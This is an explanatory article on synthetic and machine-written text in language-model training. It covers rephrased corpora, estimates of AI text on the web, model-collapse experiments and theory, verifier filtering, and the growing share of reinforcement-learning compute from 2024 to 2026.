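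The gain didn't carry over when Yandex trained a new model from scratch on a much larger corpus. Scores on factual tests fell short of expectations and were sometimes lower than after the shorter training. The team thought that each useful fact now made up too small a share of the corpus, and it extended rephrasing to about 30 percent of its factual web pages. The score on a harder factual test then rose by about 3 percentage points in a short run and about 5 in a longer one. The longer run also included all the other improvements to the corpus, such as better collection and filtering, so its gain can't be attributed to rephrasing alone.

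*It's All Training* reports a result that seems to contradict Kang and colleagues. Pleias trained three 600-million-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data. The model trained on SYNTH, a wholly synthetic corpus, scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than the two trained on human text (one on Wikipedia, the other on educational documents), and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended tests.

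The two studies measured different things. SYNTH consists largely of questions and answers, the same format as the tests, while the other two models needed a short extra round of training before they could answer multiple-choice questions. Even then, both scored at chance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The models that generated SYNTH also learned from examples supplied by a large frontier model, so some of that model's ability may have passed into the data. The SYNTH models lagged on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, as expected given their narrow set of sources. The comparison shows that synthetic text can teach a small model useful behavior very efficiently, but not that a large general model could do without the web.

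Synthetic text written for a particular subject can greatly improve a model's performance in that subject. In one experiment in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), adding synthetic legal datasets to the pretraining of a smaller Nemotron model raised its average score on a set of legal tests from 64.6 to 74.7.

### Machine-written text on the open web

Even a developer who generates no training text will collect some AI-generated text from the web. Pew Research Center (2026) used Open Pangram, an AI-text detector, to look for signs of AI authorship in English-language pages from Common Crawl. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, about 10 percent showed strong signs of AI authorship, according to The Next Web (2026). The share was more than a third among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The overall figure is lower because much of the web predates that release.

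The consultancy Graphite looked only at articles and lists. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that Graphite sampled 55,400 pages and found that 35.9 percent of new articles were mainly AI-written within a year of ChatGPT's release, and 48 percent within two years. The share has stayed at around half since early 2025. A third estimate, by researchers at Imperial College London, Stanford University and the Internet Archive, is that about 35 percent of new websites are AI-generated or AI-assisted, according to a summary by AI Directory. These estimates count different things, so they can all be roughly right.

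Detectors make mistakes in both directions. If t is the true share of machine-written pages, f is the share of human pages that a detector wrongly flags, and m is the share of machine-written pages it misses, the measured share is

t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

Graphite estimated the false positive rate, f, by running three detectors on 15,700 articles published before ChatGPT, and got 1.4 to 1.8 percent. At those rates, a measured share of 50 percent would mean a true share of about 49 percent if the detectors missed no machine-written articles, or about 55 percent if they missed one in ten. Pew Research Center found that Open Pangram flagged around 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, an error that has a slightly larger relative effect when the measured share is only 10 percent.

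Wrongly flagged pages therefore can't explain the rise, unless people have since started writing more like the models. Mixed authorship is a bigger problem, because the studies have to classify each article as human or machine-written, even when a person drafted it and a model polished it.

Developers can avoid some unlabeled machine text by choosing their sources. In the 2026 samples, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on about one in ten .com pages but only about one in a hundred .edu or .gov pages. Corpora that include many years of older text also contain less machine text. Still, whatever remains unlabeled makes the reported human share of any recent corpus somewhat too high.

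### Human content in machine wording

The human share of training data depends on how rephrased text is counted. If all of Trinity's synthetic text went into its 20-trillion-token mix, people wrote about 60 percent of the tokens. But 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens are rephrased web pages, and counting them as human text raises the share above 90 percent.

The higher figure is probably the better measure of how strongly training pushes a model toward human concepts. Learning to predict a rewritten hospital note encourages a network to represent sepsis as much as learning to predict the original does. The rewrite mostly loses the writer's phrasing and emphasis, along with odd details that the rewriting model treated as unimportant. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text used a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text, and such losses could build up over repeated generations of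 models into model collapse.

Rephrasing can also add habits that were not in the source. Yandex experimented with question-and-answer pairs written by its search models, which regularly gave a birth date when asked only for someone's age. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* warns that a model trained on such pairs may treat the date as a required part of the answer, or give a birth year instead of an age. One rewriter's habits can also spread widely. A single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, did all the rephrasing for the web data in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, which Nvidia has released for others to use.

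Text that a model composes is less closely tied to human writing than text it rephrases, though the model learned its words and categories mainly from people. Reasoning traces from RL-trained models are further removed, because RL favored steps that led to correct answers. A trillion tokens of these traces could change a model's concepts more than a trillion tokens of rephrased web pages, though both count equally toward the synthetic share of a training set. The experiments on mixtures can't show how large the difference is, because they measured loss and test scores, not the models' concepts.

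## Model collapse: what happens when models train on the output of models, 2023 to 2026

The small losses from rephrasing matter little after one round. But the next model trains partly on the rephrased text and then writes text of its own, and in 2023 researchers began to test what happens when this cycle repeats. Some found that the models got steadily worse, which they called model collapse. Others found that the decline stops if developers keep the original data.

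### The first experiments

The best-known experiment is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* a year after an earlier version. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and collected the continuations into a dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process. The published examples run to the ninth generation.

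The team measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss, so a perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34. For the generations trained only on machine text, the paper reports a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". It's unclear how this fits with the figure of 34, but it most likely means a rise from 20 to 28, or 40 percent. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes the perplexity curve in the 2023 version as rising at first, then falling back to a plateau 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's perplexity.

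In a second series, Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every generation and trained for ten passes over the data instead of five. Performance then fell only slightly.

The generated text got worse in later generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model wrote fluently about Revival architecture, though it placed the same church in two centuries. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits sorted by tail color. Overall, the original model assigned higher probability to text from later generations, but they also produced some sequences that the original model would almost never have generated.

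Some of this decline probably comes from the team's use of beam search to generate the text. Beam search keeps the few most probable continuations at each step instead of drawing at random according to the model's probabilities. It discards unlikely wording in every generation, however much data there is, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training on machine text from the effect of always picking likely text. To check whether repeated phrases were the cause, the team penalized repetition when generating text, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

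Sina Alemohammad and colleagues reported a similar decline in image generators in 2023. According to the survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), they called it model autophagy disorder, because the models consume their own output. They tried replacing the real images with generated ones, adding generated images to a fixed real set, and bringing in new real images every round. In the second setup, StyleGAN2, a generator of human faces, scored about twice as badly by the fifth round on a standard measure of distance from real photographs, then stopped getting worse. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that keeping a fixed set of real data only delays the decline, but Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues concluded from the same chart, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), that keeping that data stops it.

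### How resampling removes variety

The basic mechanism of model collapse appears even when the model is just a list of word frequencies. Suppose each new corpus has the same number of words, drawn at random according to the frequencies in the previous corpus. A word that occurred once has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from the next corpus. If it is absent, its frequency becomes zero and it cannot appear in any later corpus. A word that occurred ten times has only about a 0.005 percent chance of vanishing in one step, but its count drifts at random and may eventually reach zero. If the process continues long enough, only one word is left. Shumailov and colleagues show that each word's chance of being the one left equals its original frequency.

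Something similar happens to a bell curve. Draw M numbers from a Gaussian distribution, estimate its mean and variance from them, draw M new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean lies closer to the numbers than the true mean does, because it comes from them, so the estimate is too small by one part in M on average:

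E[vₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/M) · E[vₜ], and therefore E[vₜ] = (1 − 1/M)ᵗ · v₀

With M = 100 numbers per generation, the expected variance falls to 37 percent of its original value after 100 generations and to 0.7 percent after 500. With a million numbers per generation, it would fall by only about 0.01 percent after 100 generations.

Statisticians often correct the variance estimate by dividing by M − 1 instead of M, which keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent collapse. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 50 percent increase followed by a 50 percent decrease leaves 75 percent of the original variance. With M = 100, a typical run drops to about 36 percent of its original variance after 100 generations, while a few runs in which the variance grows keep the average from falling. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model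 Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance goes to zero with either estimate.

According to the theorem in the *Nature* paper, which uses the corrected variance estimate (dividing by M − 1), the variance goes to zero and the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean moves away from its starting point, not because the curve narrows. With the uncorrected estimate (dividing by M), the mean's expected squared distance from its starting point levels off at the original variance, so the loop does not "diverge" in this sense, but the variety still disappears.

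When models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, how quickly a word disappears depends on how often it occurred in the original corpus. Suresh and colleagues show that a word with λ occurrences has a chance of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k) of surviving k generations. A word that occurred ten times has at least a 63 percent chance of surviving ten generations and at least a 9.5 percent chance of surviving a hundred. A word that occurred a thousand times would almost certainly survive a hundred. They also retrained simple word-sequence models on their own output, a million tokens at a time, starting from wikitext2, and the observed word losses agreed with the bounds.

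Schaeffer and colleagues estimate how long it would take to reach total collapse, where only one outcome is left. The expected number of generations is proportional to the amount of data per generation times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original distribution. They conclude that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. This is reassuring only about total collapse. Rare words can disappear after a handful of generations, because each word's survival depends on its own count, however large the corpus.

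Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error: finite samples, models too inflexible to fit the data, and training procedures that favor some solutions over others. More data doesn't eliminate the last two. Even a bias that shrinks as the sample grows can accumulate over generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) works through an example in which each fit has a bias inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The successive models stay near the truth if the sample size grows faster than the square of the generation number, but drift away if it grows as a power of that number between one and two.

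How a model samples its outputs also affects the result of repeatedly training on them. In the idealized loop studied in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024), outputs can drift toward uniform randomness, but sampling at a low temperature, which favors likely outputs, leads to one output dominating the data.

### Keeping the original data

In the loops described so far, each generation's data mostly replaces the previous generation's. Developers instead keep old web pages in their archives when new ones arrive. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens when data accumulate this way, with each model training on the original data plus everything its predecessors generated.

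Linear regression makes the difference easy to calculate. A model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The true weights are w*, and every label contains random noise with variance σ². Each generation contributes T examples. The noise in the first batch of labels throws the fitted weights off by some amount e₁:

ŵ₁ = w* + e₁

The first model then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels. If the new labels replace the old, the second model inherits e₁ and adds an error of its own. After n generations,

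ŵₙ = w* + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The errors are independent and equally large on average, so the expected squared error is n times the first model's. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had proved this in an earlier paper.

If the labels accumulate, the nth model fits n batches at once, and its weights are the average of what it would have learned from each batch alone. The first n − 1 batches average to the previous model, ŵₙ₋₁. The newest batch gives ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The average is therefore

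ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

Each new error shrinks by a factor of n, and its square by n². If E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1) is the first model's expected squared error, the nth model's is

Eₙ = E₁ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < (π²/6) · E₁ ≈ 1.64 · E₁

Some of this improvement comes from having more data. The researchers therefore also considered a loop in which each dataset is as large as the accumulated one but comes entirely from the latest model. The error then grows in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is roughly the logarithm of n. As multiples of the first model's error, the results are:

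| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

By the hundredth generation, only 1 percent of the accumulated data is original, and the error has almost stopped growing. The error therefore stays bounded even as the original share approaches zero. However, it never falls below the first model's error, so in this setting synthetic data does less harm when it accumulates but still doesn't improve the model.

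Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models from scratch in each generation. The first generation learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. The losses on held-out stories were:

| Model and parameters | First | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Tenth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
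| GPT-2, 9 million, low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | n/a |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | n/a |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | n/a |

When the previous model's output replaced the training data at each generation, the GPT-2 model's typical probability for the correct token fell from about 16 percent to about 5 percent over ten generations. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1.0 made the decline far worse, which supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the results in *Nature*. Larger replacement datasets slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the fourth GPT-2 model trained with them had a loss of 2.18.

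The accumulated runs improved a little, but this is weak evidence that the models learned anything from the synthetic stories, because later models had more data and so took more training steps. When the team trained GPT-2 on a fifth of TinyStories, accumulation over four generations lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, while training the first model for three passes over the same original stories lowered it to 1.99. The accumulated runs do show that accumulation prevented the harm that replacement caused.

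The "real" data in this experiment was also machine-written, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. The experiment can still test whether models preserve a starting distribution. But stories at a kindergarten reading level contain far fewer unusual words and facts than the web does, so the experiment had little chance of detecting their loss.

The team's image experiment is more worrying in this respect. It trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of celebrities' faces. When generated images replaced the earlier training data, the generator eventually produced nearly the same face every time. When they were added to the earlier data instead, the error still increased, though much more slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but mostly lost details such as glasses and accessories, even though the model could still reconstruct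 glasses and hats when given a photograph that contained them. In a third experiment, on the shapes of drug molecules, accumulating data kept the error about level over eight generations.

### Why the results differ

The regression result relies on each generation's errors being random and independent of the last generation's, so that they partly cancel when data accumulate. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, assume instead that the synthetic labels come from a source with a fixed error. If a fraction p of n examples is synthetic, and c² is the average squared gap between the synthetic labeling rule and the true one, the error of a linear model with plenty of data is approximately

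E ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Adding data shrinks only the first term. The second remains because a model trained on a mixture learns a mixture of the two rules, which leaves it wrong by p times the gap between them. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and say that with even 1 percent synthetic data, adding more data can eventually stop helping.

The claim is correct for their model but sounds worse than it is. With p = 0.01, the permanent error is a ten-thousandth of what it would be with synthetic data alone. If σ² and c² are both 1, this error would equal the ordinary sampling error at 10,000 examples per input. With a synthetic share of 10 percent, the two would be equal at 100 examples per input, and with 45 percent, roughly the share in the *K2-Horizon* corpus, at about five. For shares that large, the quality of the text matters a great deal.

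The paper also defines synthetic data very broadly, as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. By that definition, old newspapers written entirely by people would cause strong model collapse in a model tested on recent news. The theorem is about training on the wrong distribution, and it applies to machine-written text only to the extent that the text is systematically wrong.

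Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on machine-written children's stories, had it write new ones from the same prompts, and mixed these with the originals. Even moderate shares of the new stories slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expected an eventual plateau, but they report a slowdown for these mixtures. This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that mixing in one-third rephrased text made training five to ten times faster. The results most likely differ because the synthetic text came from different sources. The GPT-2 generator was trained only on stories already in the training set, whereas Kang's rephrasing models were trained on far more text and reworded real web pages.

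Model size matters too. When trained only on synthetic stories, larger versions of GPT-2 did better than smaller ones up to about 10 billion tokens, and worse beyond about 30 billion. Dohmatob and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of reversal, because a larger model can copy the generator's mistakes more exactly once it has enough data.

Accumulation also requires computation to grow with the data, since the hundredth model trains on a hundred times as much as the first. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed compute budget, where real and synthetic data accumulate but each model trains only on a random subset of constant size. The loss rose slowly in Gaussian fitting, a more flexible kind of curve fitting and language-model fine-tuning. Later subsets contain fewer original examples on average, but the originals remain in the pool and later models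 can still draw them.

*SIGMA* (2026) reports a comparable slow decline in a different fixed-size setup. The experiment ran for 50 generations on a mix of real and synthetic text. Every generation started from the same base model, so errors could build up only in the data. The range of the generated text narrowed mildly but steadily, as measured with a separate model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.

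In *Lost in Retraining*, Roudi (2025) found that, for a broad class of statistical models including the Gaussian, a single data point from the true distribution can be enough to prevent collapse. In the Gaussian example, if one of the 100 numbers in each generation is drawn from the original curve, the expected variance settles at about 66 percent of the original instead of falling to zero. Resampling removes about 1 percent of the variance per generation, and the new number puts back a similar amount. The number has to be new each time, because reusing the same one would only pull the whole curve toward that value.

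Roudi also found that regularization, which keeps parameters from moving too far toward extreme values, can prevent collapse. These results do not show that one human document could sustain a language model. A Gaussian has only two parameters, and every draw carries information about both, whereas a fresh document about one town does not help a language model retain a rare fact about another.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some are based on the average error on real data, and require it to rise by any amount, rise catastrophically or rise without limit. Others are based on changes in the shape of the distribution, such as vanishing variance, disappearing rare cases, blurred categories or invented data. One defines collapse as additional data becoming less useful. The StyleGAN2 result counts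 as collapse under the definition that includes any increase in error, but not under the one that requires error to grow without limit.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially the deletion of all earlier data. They don't expect average error to diverge or rise catastrophically, but they do expect models to lose some rare cases, though they don't know how many. Several of them also wrote the accumulation papers, so they aren't neutral. But the evidence supports their main point. Disclosed training corpora still contain a lot of human text, and the leading laboratories already hold large collections from before ChatGPT.

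Average loss is a poor measure of what happens to rare cases, because it can look stable while a model forgets many of them. If the loss on one token in a thousand rose from 3 to 10, the average would rise by only 0.007, far less than the differences in the TinyStories experiment.

Facts are vulnerable for the same reason. Common sentence patterns occur millions of times in a corpus, while a minor historical date may occur a dozen times, so resampling tends to lose the date first. In 2025, Keisha and colleagues described how text can stay fluent while losing facts. *SynthSentry* (2026) starts from the same problem and proposes a way to detect machine-written text in training data. It also describes theoretical work suggesting that collapse removes the rarest part of the distribution instead of thinning everything evenly.

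### Selection by a verifier

A developer doesn't have to train on everything a model writes. Some of the researchers behind *Strong Model Collapse* proposed selecting the good outputs, in *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024). A verifier checks each one, and only those it accepts become training data. If the model produces output x with probability p(x), and the verifier accepts it with probability a(x), the next model learns from

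p′(x) = p(x) · a(x) / Z

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. Suppose a model solves 40 percent of a set of mathematics problems, and a verifier accepts 95 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones. Of the accepted solutions, 86 percent are correct. If the next model reproduces that proportion and goes through the same filter, the figure rises to 98 percent.

The improvement comes from information the model's own samples didn't contain. The verifier might provide it by running the code, comparing the answer with a known one or using a person's judgment. If the verifier accepted correct and wrong solutions equally often, even a strict filter wouldn't change their proportions. Some of the K2 Team's early grading scripts, which reported success without running any real tests, would have been useless for this reason.

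*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) counts both verifiers and fresh real data as sources of external information. It distinguishes limiting the decline over generations from preventing it, and reports that no closed loop without outside knowledge had yet prevented it. AlphaZero fits this pattern, since it could learn from its own games only because the rules of chess determined who won.

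People also select machine text informally. Someone who asks a model for a paragraph may fix it or throw it away before putting anything online, so the machine text that reaches the web is somewhat closer to what people accept than a random sample of model output. Nobody measured the strength of this effect in these experiments, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering for later work.

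Selection shifts the training data toward outputs the verifier accepts, which may differ from what people would have written. A test suite that checks only a program's output accepts unreadable code as readily as clear code. A grading model trained to prefer conventional proofs would gradually remove unconventional ones, including correct ones.

A verifier doesn't restore variety. Suppose 30 percent of a model's solutions use a common correct method and 1 percent use a rare correct one. A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts both at the same rate, so the ratio stays at 30 to 1, and random resampling can still eliminate the rare method. Once the model stops producing that method, no filter can bring it back. Verification keeps the synthetic data correct, but preserving rare methods requires another measure, such as retaining the human text that contains them.

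### Narrowing and new concepts

In the hospital notes, collapse would first remove rare diseases and unusual cases of common ones. After several generations, a model might still represent sepsis but associate it only with the textbook presentation. Its categories would still be human ones, but they would be cruder than a physician's, and some of the rarer ones would be missing.

Training a model to copy does not reward it for finding a better way to sort patients, because whether patients recover does not affect its loss. In the word-frequency example, the set of available words can only shrink.

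Neural networks can, however, produce sequences that their training data never contained. The jackrabbit list was one example, and later generations in the *Nature* experiment produced more such text. A model trained on that text might learn to represent a habit like this, since doing so would help it predict its training data. No person would have had the habit, but it would reflect an accumulated mistake rather than a useful discovery. Such oddities could add up over many generations of models, but the collapse experiments measured loss and variety, not the concepts inside the networks.

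Model collapse by itself is a loss of rare cases and variety. For a new and useful concept to take hold, something outside the model has to reward it. AlphaZero's unfamiliar plans, for example, spread because they won games.

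## Reinforcement learning grows from a finishing step to claims of parity, 2024 to 2026

RL gives a language model a reward from outside its own text, which most of the loops in the collapse experiments lacked. Until 2024, RL was a small finishing step. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. By February 2026, one developer claimed to have used more compute after pretraining than during it. Disclosures made between those dates use different units, and some give none, so they need converting before they reveal much about the human-text share.

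### The first reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model trained with RL to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI published a chart showing that o1's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose with training compute, but didn't disclose how much compute it used. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to a new method rather than a large increase in training compute.

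DeepSeek published enough about R1, which it released in January 2025, for outsiders to attempt an estimate. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* multiplied the number of training steps by the questions per step, the attempts at each question, the tokens per attempt, the active parameters and about eight operations per parameter:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

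That is about 20 percent of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that pretraining took. It cost roughly $1 million, compared with $5 million for pretraining.

DeepSeek hadn't yet said how many questions and attempts it used per step, so Epoch AI took 1,024 questions and 64 attempts at each from an earlier DeepSeek paper and called this choice the biggest source of uncertainty. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives 32 questions and 16 attempts at each, or 128 times fewer attempts per step. With those numbers, 10,400 steps and the same average length, the calculation gives 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2 percent of pretraining. Attempts grew longer near the end of training, and more RL followed before the final release, so the true share was higher, but probably around 1 percent or less.

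DeepSeek says training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports. The added cost is about 5 percent of the base model's. The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Epoch AI assumed, $294,000 pays for 147,000 chip-hours, or 12 days on 512 chips. At full speed, the chips could have done about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, so the RL apparently used only a few percent of their capacity. R1's RL therefore looks several times larger as a share of pretraining cost than as a share of pretraining FLOP.

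OpenAI's next disclosure, at the launch of o3 in April 2025, also gave only a relative figure. A chart showed o3 with ten times as much training compute as o1, but the presenters didn't explain the axis. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that it must show RL compute alone, because an early version of o1 scored about 25 percent on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with that little total training could hardly have done so. The argument is convincing, but o1's RL compute is unknown, so the chart doesn't give an absolute figure for o3.

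Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL. He said that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Epoch AI calculated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match the total compute of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

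### Grok 4 and equal GPU time

The first claim of parity came from xAI in July 2025. Its *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and a slide at the launch event suggested that Grok 4 had received as much RL as pretraining. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the company said it had used ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3. xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba also claimed that this was ten times as much as for any rival model, according to R&D World. OpenAI, at least, had published no absolute figure for RL compute that could be used to check his claim.

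xAI didn't give a unit for the comparison with pretraining. It was probably GPU time, which converts to FLOP as follows:

FLOP = number of GPUs × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that it actually does. An outside estimate, which xAI hasn't confirmed, assumes that Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3, on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months at 40 percent utilization:

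100,000 × 7.8 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

In the same estimate, GPU utilization during RL is a quarter to a third of its level in pretraining. If RL and pretraining used equal GPU time, RL would have taken 7.5 × 10²⁵ to 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 to 33 percent of the pretraining figure. Pretraining would still account for 75 to 80 percent of Grok 4's training FLOP.

The efficiency gap between pretraining and RL is the least certain number here. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining. For RL, it assumes 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give a gap of about 2.3 or 7 times, so with equal GPU time, RL could use 44 percent or 14 percent as many FLOP as pretraining. Grok 4 did not reach parity in FLOP under any of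 these assumptions.

Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, and warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. Under the outside estimate, pretraining alone would take about 220 million hours, and the total would be twice that with an equal amount of RL. The two estimates differ on the size of the run, but this doesn't affect the ratio, which depends only on how the time was divided and on the efficiency gap.

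### GPT-5 and the reuse of a base model

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks its final training run used less compute than that of its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than the one before it. The explanation is that the new RL methods could replace much of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning-focused post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. Post-training rises from 1 percent to 9 percent of total spending, even though the amount spent on it stays the same.

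OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI lacked the time, the computing capacity for experiments and enough good tasks, and that waiting would have put it at a disadvantage to competitors.

Kourabi and Patel (2026) go further in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, stating that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. They write for SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, and don't say how they know. Their claim fits Epoch AI's account of a smaller model with more post-training. If it is right, OpenAI's flagship models improved for 18 months without a new base model. RL would have reduced human text's share of training, while the amount of human text behind each model stayed about the same.

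The size of OpenAI's RL runs can still only be inferred. *How well does RL scale* compares how many tokens o3 and GPT-5 need to reach the same scores, and finds a difference consistent with GPT-5 having ten times o3's RL compute. Combined with the increase from o1 to o3, that would give GPT-5 100 times o1's RL compute. OpenAI hasn't published how o1's RL compute compared with the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. If it was 1 percent, GPT-5's RL would have reached parity with that pretraining, but if it was 0.1 percent, GPT-5's RL would have reached only 10 percent.

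Other laboratories seem to have moved more slowly. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro took less than 5 percent as much compute as its pretraining at launch, and that the ratio was around 5 percent for Alibaba's Qwen team in January 2026. They give no calculation for either number.

### Larger shares at DeepSeek and Cursor

*DeepSeek-V3.2*, published in December 2025, puts the post-training budget above 10 percent of the cost of pretraining, and elsewhere gives the same figure for RL alone. The difference may be small, because fine-tuning usually costs little. More importantly, the paper doesn't make clear whether the budget includes the specialist models that DeepSeek first trained with RL in areas such as mathematics and coding. Those models generated fine-tuning data for the final model, which DeepSeek then trained with more RL.

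"Cost" suggests money or GPU time rather than FLOP. If RL used the chips three to four times less efficiently than pretraining, 10 percent of the cost would be about 3 percent of the FLOP. Still, by DeepSeek's own figures, the share roughly doubled in less than a year, from 5 percent for R1. DeepSeek attributes some of the weaknesses of open models to too little post-training compute and expects more RL to improve reasoning further.

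Two months later, *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the code-editor company Cursor, reported that post-training had used more compute than pretraining. It also reported 20 times as much RL as for Cursor's first model, on the same base model. The announcement doesn't name the base model or say how it measured compute. If the comparison is in GPU time, post-training would have needed three or four times as much GPU time as pretraining to match it in FLOP.

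Cursor gives a still higher figure for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that 85 percent of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL", and the additional training includes continued pretraining. For the previous version, *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes next-token prediction on mostly code, followed by a short round of fine-tuning and then RL. Cursor doesn't say how the 85 percent was divided for Composer 2.5. RL took more than half of the total compute only if the additional training took less than 35 percentage points. Some of the 85 percent may also have gone to training on human text, since people wrote much of the code available for training.

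The remaining 15 percent is the work of Moonshot AI, which trained and released Kimi K2.5, the model Composer 2.5 starts from. According to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a weak source, Cursor's chart shows 7.5 percent each for Kimi K2.5 and its predecessor, Kimi K2.

A high percentage also doesn't imply a large amount of RL. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for R1's base model, the pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that is 15 percent of the total, Cursor's 85 percent would be roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and if it is 7.5 percent, roughly 3 × 10²⁵. Both figures are less than half of the outside estimate for Grok 4's RL. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, and the share may fall because that compute will also cover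 pretraining.

| Date | Model | Claim | Unit | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2024 | o1 | Amount of RL undisclosed | None | Epoch AI, on OpenAI's silence |
| Jan. 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | RL about 20% of pretraining; the settings disclosed later imply far less | FLOP | Epoch AI, estimate |
| Apr. 2025 | o3 | Ten times o1's RL | Not stated | OpenAI's chart, as Epoch AI reads it |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | RL "at pretraining scale" | Not stated, probably GPU time | xAI |
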